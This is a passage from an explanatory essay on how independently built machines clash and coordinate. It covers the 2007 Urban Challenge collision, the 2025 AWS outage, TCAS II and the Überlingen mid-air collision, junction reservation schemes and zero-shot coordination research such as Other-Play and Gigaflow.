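- **Turning sensor readings into objects.** Cornell's method sometimes created obstacles that weren't there. MIT's method avoided many false alarms about moving objects but missed slow vehicles.
- **Anticipating what the other car would do.** Talos made no allowance for a stopped car starting again, and Skynet made none for a car beside it turning in.
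- **Putting lanes ahead of distance from other vehicles.** Both cars were trying to get into the same lane at the best angle. This behaviour suited a qualifying test in which they had to get clear of oncoming traffic quickly, but the main circuit was one-way.

People on the course behaved differently. During the first encounter in the table, a chase driver drove onto the curb to avoid passing close in front of Skynet, although officials had paused Skynet and there was room on the road. Drivers of the Tauruses couldn't make eye contact with a robot, so they watched its front wheels to guess where it would go.

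### Telephone lines and a cloud outage

Telephone engineers had already faced a simpler version of this problem. Suppose a customer has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy. If a second caller rings during a conversation, call waiting requires the network to alert the customer, but call forwarding requires it to send the caller to another number.

Each feature works as described. Examining either one more closely would not show which should take priority, because that depends on what the customer wants. If nobody has decided, the outcome may depend on which feature responds first. Engineers call this *feature interaction*, and researchers held a series of workshops on it starting in 1992. A priority rule solves the problem, but someone has to write it for the line as a whole.

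A much more damaging clash occurred at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in its Northern Virginia region. The disruption took down the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the programs that maintain the database's entries in DNS, the internet's address directory. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect. AWS runs the copies independently in separate zones, so that updates can continue if one copy fails. Before it begins to apply a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one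 applied. That night, two Enactors clashed as follows:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, began updating addresses and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached the database's main address and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check was by then out of date.
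4. The second Enactor cleaned up by deleting plans much older than its own, including the one that the slow Enactor had just put into effect.

This emptied the address record and prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored the addresses after two hours and 37 minutes, but other services continued to have problems until the following afternoon.

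Another interaction caused part of that later trouble. AWS was bringing new servers into service before their network settings had reached them. Some healthy servers therefore failed automatic health checks, and the system removed them, then put them back when they passed the next check. The constant switching overloaded the checking system, which led to more capacity being removed. Engineers stopped this by turning off automatic removal.

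Retrying a delayed update and deleting obsolete plans are both sensible. Running three Enactors protected AWS against losing one, but it also made it possible for them to overwrite and delete each other's work. The same company built all three to one design, so this kind of clash does not require rival makers or machine learning.

### Are these just ordinary faults?

A sceptic could accept every detail of these cases and still blame the individual machines. In a later version of their paper, Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2009) find the root causes of the collision in both teams' system designs. The extra 3 m of lane was a bug, and without it Talos would have waited behind the chase vehicle. Talos also treated a slow car as a fixed object both when it hit Caroline and when it crossed in front of Ben. That looks like a defect in Talos itself, which a slow tractor could also have exposed.

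AWS likewise attributes its outage to a "latent defect". An Enactor that checked a plan's age in the same step as writing it would not have replaced a new plan with an old one.

Some of the examples offered for this view are also weak. Chiodo and Müller include Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They say a technician forgot to copy new code to a server, and the firm's system kept repeating orders it had already completed. That could have happened whatever other firms' programs were doing. They also observe that one party can often stop a harmful loop alone, as one bookseller did on Amazon by turning off its pricing program. A sceptic could conclude that each maker should simply protect its own system.

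One reply is that the defects in the two cars did little harm until the cars met. According to Fletcher and colleagues, Talos would have completed its pass if Skynet had stayed still, and would have given way if Skynet had been moving faster than 3 m/s. With no other car nearby, Skynet would only have lost time. A hesitant human driver in Skynet's place would probably have noticed a car alongside and waited. People often make up for another driver's mistakes in this way, so a machine may do well among people despite a weakness that becomes dangerous around another machine.

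Apart from the lane bug, Fletcher and colleagues regard the faults as hard trade-offs. If MIT had lowered the speed threshold, Talos would have misclassified more walls as moving cars and braked for them. False obstacles of this kind had stopped Skynet. The best threshold depends on the surroundings: 3 m/s is workable among parked cars and fast traffic, but a poor choice among robots that creep through junctions.

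Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), a blogger's account of Leveson's position, reports that she always attributes accidents to design error, because a good design would have included controls against the hazard. She would therefore accept that these systems were badly designed, but she would look for the error in the whole system, not only in its individual parts. Her position is hard to refute, since almost any accident can be blamed on the design of some larger system. A fairer test is whether studying the whole reveals hazards that studying the parts would miss.

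By that test, the AWS outage supports her view, because the single check looks adequate until one considers a second Enactor working at the same time. The telephone example supports it more strongly, because neither feature has a defect to repair. The collision supports it only in part. A better Talos would have avoided the collision, but explaining why it happened at that moment required the logs of both cars.

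One clear example is enough to prove that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole, but proving that interactions cause more harm than ordinary breakdowns would take much more evidence than these cases provide. MIT News' *Engineering a safer world* describes a broader search, in which the engineer Grady Lee applied Leveson's approach to the American missile defence system. He found that components that worked well individually had problems together. Lee runs a company that he founded with Leveson, so he is not an independent judge of the method. Two collisions among eleven prototypes in 2007 are also no basis for estimating the collision rate among today's cars.

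The disagreement with RSS is partly about how many assumptions engineers can list in advance. Regulators can set a common braking limit because everyone knows that braking matters. MIT's programmers assumed that a stationary object inside a junction would be something like a signpost or a tree, and rival makers negotiating common limits might never have discussed that assumption.

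## The view that machines need a shared protocol or a common coordinator

Two makers can't compare assumptions that neither has thought to write down, but their machines could still resolve conflicts when they meet. Under a *shared protocol*, machines exchange messages in a fixed form and follow fixed rules about who does what. A *coordinator* is a single program or person that decides for all of them. Either might have helped Talos in 2007. If Skynet had sent a message that it was about to move, Talos would not have had to infer whether the object in the junction was a car or a tree.

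Airliners have used a shared protocol since 1990 as part of TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which warns pilots of a possible collision and recommends how to avoid it. At least 25,000 aircraft carry the system, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe. Four companies sell the equipment, and their products differ slightly, but all use the same rules for avoiding collisions and coordinating with other aircraft, so one company's unit works with another's.

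### How two aircraft agree on who climbs

TCAS II works independently of controllers on the ground. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically, usually with their altitude. It uses successive replies to calculate each aircraft's distance and how fast that distance is shrinking. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before the two aircraft are closest. For example, two jets 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds.

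A first alert, "traffic, traffic", typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach and prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, a *resolution advisory* follows with 15 to 35 seconds left and instructs the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. TCAS II never recommends a turn, because it cannot measure sideways positions accurately enough.

Both aircraft would still be in danger if both climbed. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, describes how the two computers prevent this:

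1. Each computer works out what would happen if its own aircraft climbed and if it descended. It looks for the direction that gives more vertical separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so.
2. Before choosing, it checks whether the other aircraft has already sent a message about its own choice.
3. If no message has arrived, it chooses freely and transmits a restriction. An aircraft that has chosen to climb limits the other to descending. It repeats this once a second for as long as the advisory lasts.
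4. The second computer usually detects the danger slightly later. By then it has the message, so it chooses the opposite direction and sends a restriction of its own.
5. Occasionally both computers detect the danger at the same moment and choose the same direction. The aircraft with the higher address then reverses its choice.

The address is a 24-bit number that identifies the aircraft's transponder. Comparing two different addresses always breaks the tie, even though a higher number has nothing to do with which aircraft is better placed to climb. Nothing in the scores could break the tie between the two cars at the narrow gap. The messages can also be short and simple, because the crews share a goal and have no reason to bluff.

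The computers coordinate only whether each aircraft climbs or descends. Each computer independently sets how steep its aircraft's manoeuvre should be, and the pilot then has about five seconds to start it.

The FAA estimates from safety studies that TCAS reduces the number of near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of what it would otherwise be. The estimate includes some near collisions that TCAS itself would cause. The studies assume that pilots respond as the computers expect.

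### Two instructions over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet as they converged, and both had TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and radio traffic.

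Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace. One of the two on duty was resting, as managers had allowed for years when traffic was light. The other was covering two workstations and trying to arrange the landing of a delayed Airbus. Technicians had switched the radar to a reduced mode for maintenance, which removed the visual conflict warning from his screen, and he noticed the two jets late.

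| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller orders a quick descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begins to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the pilot starts to comply about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
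| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down." The controller then made matters worse by telling the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he believed he had solved the problem and turned his attention back to the Airbus. A call from the Airbus drowned out part of the Boeing's report.

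The two computers had communicated successfully, and one advised a climb while the other advised a descent. Simulations for the investigation showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had complied. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted as well. However, one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

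The two crews had also learned different rules. The Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing's operator based its training on American guidance that the BFU considered unambiguous. International rules left pilots free to use their best judgement and did not cover an advisory that contradicted a controller. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could easily take to mean that the controller came first.

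As with call waiting and call forwarding, somebody had to decide which instruction should win, and pilots everywhere had to learn the same answer.

### What changed after the collision

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS over the controller. Under the current rules, as EUROCONTROL sets them out, a pilot must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A pilot who cannot follow the advisory must still never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path and reply only "Roger".

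The rule's weak point is that the controller may not know about the advisory. Some countries now send it to the controller's screen automatically, but elsewhere the controller depends on a radio call from a busy crew. Until that call, the controller may keep issuing instructions that the pilot has to refuse.

Engineers also changed the logic for reversing an advisory. In 2002, TCAS could already reverse one if the aircraft's movements made its first advice wrong. But the version on both jets required them to be more than 100 feet apart in altitude in the new direction. This rule was meant to prevent frequent changes of advice, which would lose the pilots' trust. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost level with each other, so neither computer reversed its advisory.

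An earlier case occurred in January 2001, when a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 with 677 people on board between them nearly collided over Japan. The 747's crew had followed a controller's order to descend instead of an advisory to climb. Sudden manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 people. Engineers had developed a correction before the Überlingen collision, and according to the BFU it would have separated the two jets there if the Boeing's crew had followed the new advice.

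The improved version, TCAS II 7.1, detects when two aircraft are following each other up or down. It reverses the advice to the aircraft that has been complying, then gives the other advice that matches what it is already doing. At Überlingen, it would have told the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to keep descending. It waits at least 10 seconds after the first advisory, to give a slow pilot time to comply, and does not reverse in the last 4 seconds, when a pilot could hardly respond. The reversal can work even if the aircraft that is not complying has an older version of TCAS.

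The protocol now adjusts when someone doesn't follow it, but this change took a long time. The technical standard for version 7.1 appeared in 2008, and Europe did not make it compulsory until 2015, according to FlightGlobal. EUROCONTROL counted eight more cases of the same pattern in European airspace in the five years after the collision.

### ACAS X

Programmers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, a computer calculates in advance the best response to a huge number of possible situations and stores the answers in a table.

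To build the table, engineers give the computer a statistical model of how aircraft move and a set of penalties for different outcomes. A collision carries a very large penalty, and an unnecessary alert or a reversal carries a smaller one. A method called *dynamic programming* then finds the action with the best expected result in each situation. In flight, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds of nearby aircraft about once a second, allowing for measurement error, and looks up the best action, which is often to do nothing.

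The family includes Xa for airliners, Xo for special operations such as approaches to parallel runways, Xu for larger drones and sXu for small ones. Xu can also recommend turns.

An aircraft with ACAS Xa can encounter one with the older TCAS II in flight. The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, describes the new system as fully interoperable with the old one in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*. The two systems reach their decisions in quite different ways, so a shared protocol does not require shared reasoning. Each side needs only to send the right message and comply with the one it receives, which would let rival carmakers keep their driving software secret.

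A regulation from the European Union (2025) now requires large aeroplanes to carry either system. It applies to turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5.7 tonnes at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers, but exempts unmanned aircraft. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL still could not say when the first aircraft with ACAS Xa would fly in Europe, because regulators had not yet approved some of its components.

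### Reserving a place in a junction

Cars have much less room than aircraft and can't climb. In 2004 Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed giving each junction its own coordinator, a program called an *intersection manager* that takes reservations from approaching driverless cars.

A car may not enter the junction without a reservation. To request one, it radios the manager its expected arrival time, speed, size and intended route. The manager divides the junction into a grid of small squares and simulates the car's passage moment by moment. If every square is free when the car would occupy it, the manager grants the reservation. If another car has already reserved any of those squares for the same moment, the manager rejects the request, and the approaching car slows down and sends another.

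Suppose car A has booked a square in the middle of the junction from 4.0 to 4.8 seconds from now. Car B, on the crossing road, would occupy the same square from 4.5 to 5.3 seconds, so the manager rejects its request. Car B slows a little and books a slot half a second later, and neither car stops. At a traffic light, one of them might have waited half a minute while the crossing road was empty.

In Dresner and Stone's first simulations, the average delay could be more than a hundred times shorter than with traffic lights. No cars turned in those simulations, though the researchers added turns later, and every vehicle was automated and kept to its booking. The result therefore shows how much time lights waste when vehicles can follow a precise schedule, but not how much time would be saved on a street with cyclists and human drivers.

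The scheme would have prevented most of the trouble at the narrow gap, because the manager always decides who goes first. If a request or its reply is lost, the car has no reservation and stops, which causes a delay but not a crash. A car that breaks down in the junction is a harder case, because it occupies squares the manager has reserved for other cars, and those cars still need their own sensors and brakes to avoid hitting it.

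### A fleet with one controller

Some warehouses go further and let central software direct every robot. The British online grocer Ocado stores goods in stacks of crates under a large grid, and robots move along the top and lift out the crates needed for each order. The robots all belong to one company and share one task, so they don't have to negotiate with a competitor's machines.

In July 2021, a fire broke out at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, in south-east London. Ocado attributed it to a collision between three robots on the grid but did not explain in its announcement why they had collided, which limits what can be learned from the case. The software may have sent two robots to the same place, or a robot may have failed to stop or been in a different position from the one the software had recorded. The 2019 fire that destroyed Ocado's warehouse in Andover had a different cause, an electrical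 fault in a charging unit.

A central plan can rule out conflicts between the routes it assigns, but it can't guarantee that wheels grip or that a robot reports its position correctly. The robots at Erith were close together because the system gets its speed from packing them tightly. When three of them collided, Ocado had to suspend work at the warehouse and cancel customers' orders.

### Messages between cars

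Carmakers and governments have worked on direct radio messages between vehicles for more than twenty years. A car broadcasts its position, speed and direction, typically ten times a second, so others can detect a car around a corner or one braking several vehicles ahead. Such a message would have given Skynet the speed of Talos, which its side lasers could not measure. It would not have determined which of the two should enter the lane first, because the basic messages between cars describe only each car's position and motion. TCAS also exchanges information about which way each aircraft should move.

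In 2017 the US federal road safety agency proposed requiring every new car to broadcast messages to nearby vehicles, but it withdrew the plan in 2023. By then regulators had given more than half of the radio band reserved for vehicle communication to Wi-Fi. In November 2024 they adopted final rules for the rest, based on a radio standard derived from mobile phone technology.

In Europe, Volkswagen began fitting a Wi-Fi-based communication system to its Golf around 2020, though no law required it. The European Commission had wanted common rules that favoured this technology, but member states rejected them in 2019 after supporters of the mobile phone standard objected. China chose the mobile phone standard early, set aside a radio band for it in 2018 and selected 20 cities and city groups in 2024 for trials that connect cars with roadside equipment.

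Radios of the two types can't decode each other's signals. Either standard would have been good enough if everyone had used it, so the industry faced the same coordination problem that its radios were supposed to solve. Cars could not settle on a standard by exchanging messages, so the choice fell to regulators, who either chose different standards or did not choose one.

### Flight plans for drones

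Drones start from a better position because, apart from some light aircraft, regulators don't have to let old aircraft without radios keep flying for decades. Operators are also used to asking for permission.

In July 2024, American regulators allowed two competing delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly drones beyond their operators' sight in the same airspace near Dallas. The companies use software that shares their planned flights. Each plan reserves a volume of air for a set time, and if a new plan overlaps with an existing one, the operator changes the new plan before take-off. This is Dresner and Stone's idea without a single manager, because each company runs its own planning software and the programs exchange only what they need to detect an overlap. In August 2025, the regulators proposed national rules that would cover such services.

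European rules for similar services took effect in January 2023, but they apply only where a country has designated the airspace for them. In December 2022, engineers finished the technical standard for the small-drone version of ACAS X, which is meant to prevent collisions in the last seconds before impact. EUROCONTROL noted in April 2025 that regulators had not approved either drone version for European airspace. Planning flights before take-off to keep drones apart is therefore further along than devices that let them avoid each other in the air.

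### The cost of waiting for everyone else

A radio would add at most a few hundred dollars to the price of a car, but unlike RSS, it would do very little for the first buyers. If one car in ten has a radio and cars meet at random, both cars have one in only 1% of meetings. That share rises to 25% when half of all cars have radios, and is still only 81% when 90% do.

Aviation found a way to reduce collision risk without requiring every aircraft to carry the same system. According to the FAA, manufacturers in the late 1960s and early 1970s built collision avoidance systems that worked in staged tests but would have protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment. Engineers then designed a system around the transponders that airliners, military aircraft and many private planes already carried for ground radar, so the first aircraft to install it gained protection against most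 of the traffic around them. TCAS II grew out of that design and adds coordination messages when both aircraft have it.

Work on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft began soon after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Congress made the system, TCAS II, compulsory only after another collision, over Cerritos, California, in 1986, and airlines had until the end of 1993 to install it. TCAS II still gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

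Carmakers could copy the design by using messages to supplement sensors that work on every vehicle. Dresner and Stone did something similar in a later version of their junction system, where human drivers obey ordinary traffic lights and automated cars may also reserve a path through a red light when the junction is clear. But much of the benefit disappears as the share of human drivers rises, because the manager has to keep whole lanes open for cars whose movements it can't schedule.

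Joining a protocol and then ignoring it can be worse than never joining. EUROCONTROL warns that an aircraft whose pilot disregards a TCAS advisory may create more risk than one without TCAS, because its computer has already restricted what the other aircraft's computer can choose. Similarly, a car that coordinates with nearby cars by radio could endanger them if a careless software update made it ignore the protocol.

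### Messages that are wrong

TCAS does not verify the altitude that another aircraft reports, and the FAA lists this among the system's limits. On the road, there would be many more senders, and they would have more reasons to lie. Someone could broadcast a phantom car to stop traffic. A taxi company might claim that its cars will arrive earlier than they will, or reserve several slots at a junction and cancel the ones it doesn't need.

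Engineers can attach a digital signature to each message to prove that an approved device sent it, but an approved device can still have a faulty sensor. A receiving car can compare the message with what its own cameras and radar detect. It can also follow a rule that messages may make it drive more cautiously but never less, so a false message could cause unnecessary braking but could not make the car pull out in front of a lorry. This rule gives up some of the benefit of messaging, because a car would still slow down at a blind corner after receiving word that the road was clear.

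To discourage excessive reservations, a manager can allow each car only one at a time and penalise companies that often leave theirs unused. This works because the manager keeps a record, which two cars meeting once on a side street don't have.

### When the coordinator fails

If a junction manager crashes, the whole junction stops working, and the failure of a citywide manager could stop traffic across the city. Zurich air traffic control on the night of the collision was an extreme case of dependence on a single point. The telephone lines were also down for maintenance, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision could not get through to warn his colleague.

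TCAS shows that a protocol can work without a central coordinator. Any two aircraft can coordinate their manoeuvres without help from the ground, and the computers on the two aircraft at Überlingen did so while the ground system was failing. The method works best with few aircraft. When several are in conflict at once, TCAS looks for a single manoeuvre that avoids all of them, but the FAA acknowledges that it may not achieve the desired separation from each. Its designers planned for at most 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, whereas a busy junction can have that many vehicles within a hundred metres, with much less time to negotiate.

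Large junctions may therefore need a manager, with the cars' own rules as a backup. But a backup adds a second authority, as TCAS did when it was introduced alongside air traffic controllers. Every car would have to know when the manager's instructions stop applying. If half of them revert to their own rules after two seconds without a message from the manager and the rest wait for five, some will be driving on reservations that others no longer respect.

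## The view that machines should be trained to deal with strangers

Junction managers and radio standards do little until many vehicles have adopted them. Some machine-learning researchers would rather train each machine to work with partners it has never met. Human drivers already do this when they rent a car in a foreign city and get through its narrow streets without knowing any of the other drivers. If machines could learn the same skill, a maker wouldn't need to know whose machines its own would meet.

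Researchers call the skill *zero-shot coordination*, because the agent must work with a partner it has never practised with. The term comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). One example in the paper is a group of firms whose driverless cars meet in unfamiliar traffic situations every day. The firms can't settle in advance what each car will do, but they can agree on how to train the cars. In the strict version of the problem, all partners are therefore trained by the same method. In the harder case, called *ad-hoc teamplay*, the partner may be a person or may have learned in some other way.

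### How training partners develop private habits

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. In self-play, the program controls every player. Self-play works very well in chess and Go, where the opponent improves along with the program and keeps exposing its weaknesses, so the program has to keep trying new things.

In cooperative games, two partners stop exploring once they find a habit that works, because neither can gain by trying something else alone (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025, *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*). Another training run that starts from different random numbers may settle on a different habit that works equally well. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls these habits "handshakes".

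### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1.0 and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Two agents that train together will agree on one of the 1.0 levers, say the third, and get the maximum score every time, so they have no reason to choose the 0.9 lever. An agent from another run will also have settled on a 1.0 lever, but there is only a one in nine chance that it is the third. Agents from different runs therefore score about 0.11 on average when paired. They would score 0.9 every time if both had learned to pull the 0.9 lever, which is the only one that strangers can both single out, because the other nine are indistinguishable.

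| Habit learned in training | Score with training partner | Score with a stranger who learned the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Pull one of the 1.0 levers | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Pull the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Strangers would do better choosing the odd lever even if its reward were only 0.2, because any reward above 0.11 beats guessing among the other nine.

Self-play looks for the two policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected score *J*(π₁, π₂). Hu and colleagues propose a different target, which they call *Other-Play*:

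maximise the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every φ,

where φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine 1.0 levers in any way, but it can't move the 0.9 lever without changing the payoffs. Training then goes as follows:

1. Before each round, the computer renumbers the nine equal levers at random, separately for each player.
2. Each player chooses by the numbers it sees. If both choose "lever 3", they will usually pull different levers.
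3. The players score only if they have pulled the same physical lever, and the program adjusts its policy to the result.

Pulling lever 3 now scores only 1/9 even in training, while the 0.9 lever still scores 0.9. Hu and colleagues ran the experiment from 30 random starts, and the agents learned to pull the 0.9 lever and scored just as well with strangers as with their training partners. Hu and colleagues also prove that if one maker trains its agents this way, another maker can't do better than to use the same method.

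Other-Play can help strangers choose the same lever only if one lever differs from the rest. If all ten levers paid 1.0, no training method would get strangers an average payoff above 0.1. Drivers need a law on whether to keep left or right for the same reason, since either side works equally well if everyone uses it. Relabelling would not reconcile the first-come and uphill rules at the narrow gap either, because it can't turn a rule based on arrival time into one based on slope. Two runs of Other-Play could therefore settle on different rules.

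### From levers to a card game

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They try to play cards of five colours in the right order, and a perfect score is 25. A player can use a hint to point out, for example, all the blue cards in a partner's hand. Hints are limited, so experienced partners often agree on extra meanings for them.

Agents also develop such agreements in self-play, but only with their own partners. One of Hu and colleagues' agents hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

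Other-Play makes this code useless by shuffling the names of the colours separately for each player. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using several network designs and random starts, and then had them play with one another. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict whether each of their cards was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
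|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Basic method with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Prediction exercise | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Prediction exercise with Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so nobody could have told from them that the first method's agents were nearly useless with strangers. The prediction exercise alone helped more than Other-Play alone, perhaps because it made agents more likely to act on the information they had about the cards instead of on a code. Other-Play worked best with the simplest networks. Larger ones developed more varied strategies and coordinated less well. Some private codes also survived the shuffling, because an agent could use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

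Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of the Other-Play games and 85% of the self-play games. The difference is clear for such a small test, but 15.75 is well below the 22 points that Other-Play agents scored with one another.

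The self-play agent in that test came from a group that averaged 20.99 in cross-play between agents that differed only in their random start. It scored less than half that with people. A high cross-play score among one laboratory's agents is therefore weak evidence of how well they will play with anyone else.

Other-Play also requires the programmer to supply the list of relabellings. In Hanabi the colours are an obvious choice, but Cui and colleagues point out that finding such symmetries in general is computationally hard. They got competitive results in Hanabi without a list by training agents at a series of levels, each learning to respond to the agent one level below. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar idea without success. Cui and colleagues made it work by training all the levels at the same time.

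It was also unclear whether Other-Play would still work when separate teams programmed it with small differences. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 versions of the method that differed in details such as network design and learning schedule, and trained eight agents with each. They kept the 11 versions whose agents played competently with their own partners in Yokai, another cooperative game. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

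This is encouraging for firms that could agree on a training method but not on detailed rules. But one team wrote all the versions and tested one method in one game. Rival carmakers would also have to agree to use the method, so strict zero-shot coordination still requires some prior agreement, though less than a radio standard does.

### Many kitchens and many cooks

Without such an agreement, an agent needs to cope with partners that learned differently. Researchers often train it with a varied group, for example self-play agents saved at early, middle and late stages of their training, so that it practises with both clumsy and skilled partners. They often test this in *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score by delivering soups.

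Jha and colleagues varied the kitchen instead of the partner. Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ layouts, and a single agent practised with itself across a huge variety of them. They first tried the idea in a simpler game where two players must move to different green squares. Ordinary self-play agents learned habits such as "red goes up, blue goes down" and failed with strangers. Agents trained with varied partners could respond to a stranger's choice, but failed when the squares moved.

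The agent that had trained with squares in random positions did well in both situations. With new partners on a new layout, it scored 0.931, where a perfect player would have scored 0.955. A habit like "go up" doesn't help much when the goal is in a different place every time. In tests with people in *Overcooked*, this kind of agent scored higher than agents trained with varied partners, and people rated it the best partner.

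Varied surroundings don't always prevent private habits, though. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a game with two goals in which both players have to reach the same goal and stay there. An agent trained like those of Jha and colleagues coped with new goal positions but did noticeably worse with new partners. Agents from different runs also behaved differently in the same situation in *Overcooked*. When a cook held an onion below a pot, some agents usually went left and others went up to the pot.

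Zhang and colleagues therefore used these differences in training. They first trained a group of partners across many kitchens, keeping early and late versions of each. They then trained a new agent with all of them, again in many kitchens, and had it predict what the game would look like a moment later, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's next move. When both the goals and the partner were unfamiliar, the agent scored about twice as high as the one trained only in varied surroundings.

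Zhang and colleagues also had 73 people play short games with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. Teams with the new agent scored highest on average, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. Jha and colleagues had got poor results when they combined varied partners with varied kitchens, so adding variety isn't enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction exercise, their agent did clearly worse with strangers.

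Researchers still disagree about which kind of variety matters most. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training with varied partners often fails to prepare an agent for new ones. They vary the training by blocking off some of the game's situations, and report good results with people as well. For Hanabi, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides simulated human partners built from more than 100,000 human games. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses small versions of Hanabi to test language models.

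The players in all of these games have exactly the same goal, but on the road, a car that learned to expect every other car to cooperate could repeatedly lose its turn to one that pushed in.

### A billion kilometres of practice

The largest published example in driving comes from Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator called Gigaflow, which was used to train a driving policy without any recordings of human drivers. It ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. In under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, the policy drove 1.6 billion simulated km, more than three times as far as Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The researchers put the cost at less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 for the whole run.

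One neural network controlled every road user, but the researchers gave each a different size and its own penalties for collisions, running red lights, leaving the road and harsh acceleration. Lengths ranged from 0.8 m, about the size of a pedestrian, to 7 m, about the size of a small truck. Some road users were cautious, others ran red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Each could observe the positions and speeds of those nearby, but not their destinations or penalties, so it had to be ready for any of these types.

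The researchers made some drivers worse to train a defensive driver that stays safe without others' cooperation. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason and then carried on.

Skynet, the Cornell car that kept stopping and starting in 2007, would not have been unusual in Gigaflow's traffic. A policy that treated stationary objects in junctions as fixtures, as MIT's software did, would probably have hit many such cars there and changed its behaviour. Training with varied partners can expose assumptions that nobody thought to write down, which is a strong argument for it. The designers need to include cars that stop and start without warning, but they don't need to know why a particular rival's car would do so.

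The policy also learned to merge at a bottleneck where an accident had blocked every lane but one. Early in training, cars crashed or never got out of the far lane. After about 90 million km of practice, every car got through in all 100 trial runs.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy, without further training, on three driving benchmarks built by others. A perfect score is 100.

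| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier program | Other cars in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 94.7 | 88.3 | Follow programmed rules, with staged hazards |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 | Follow the centre of the lane |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 | Follow routes that human drivers took |

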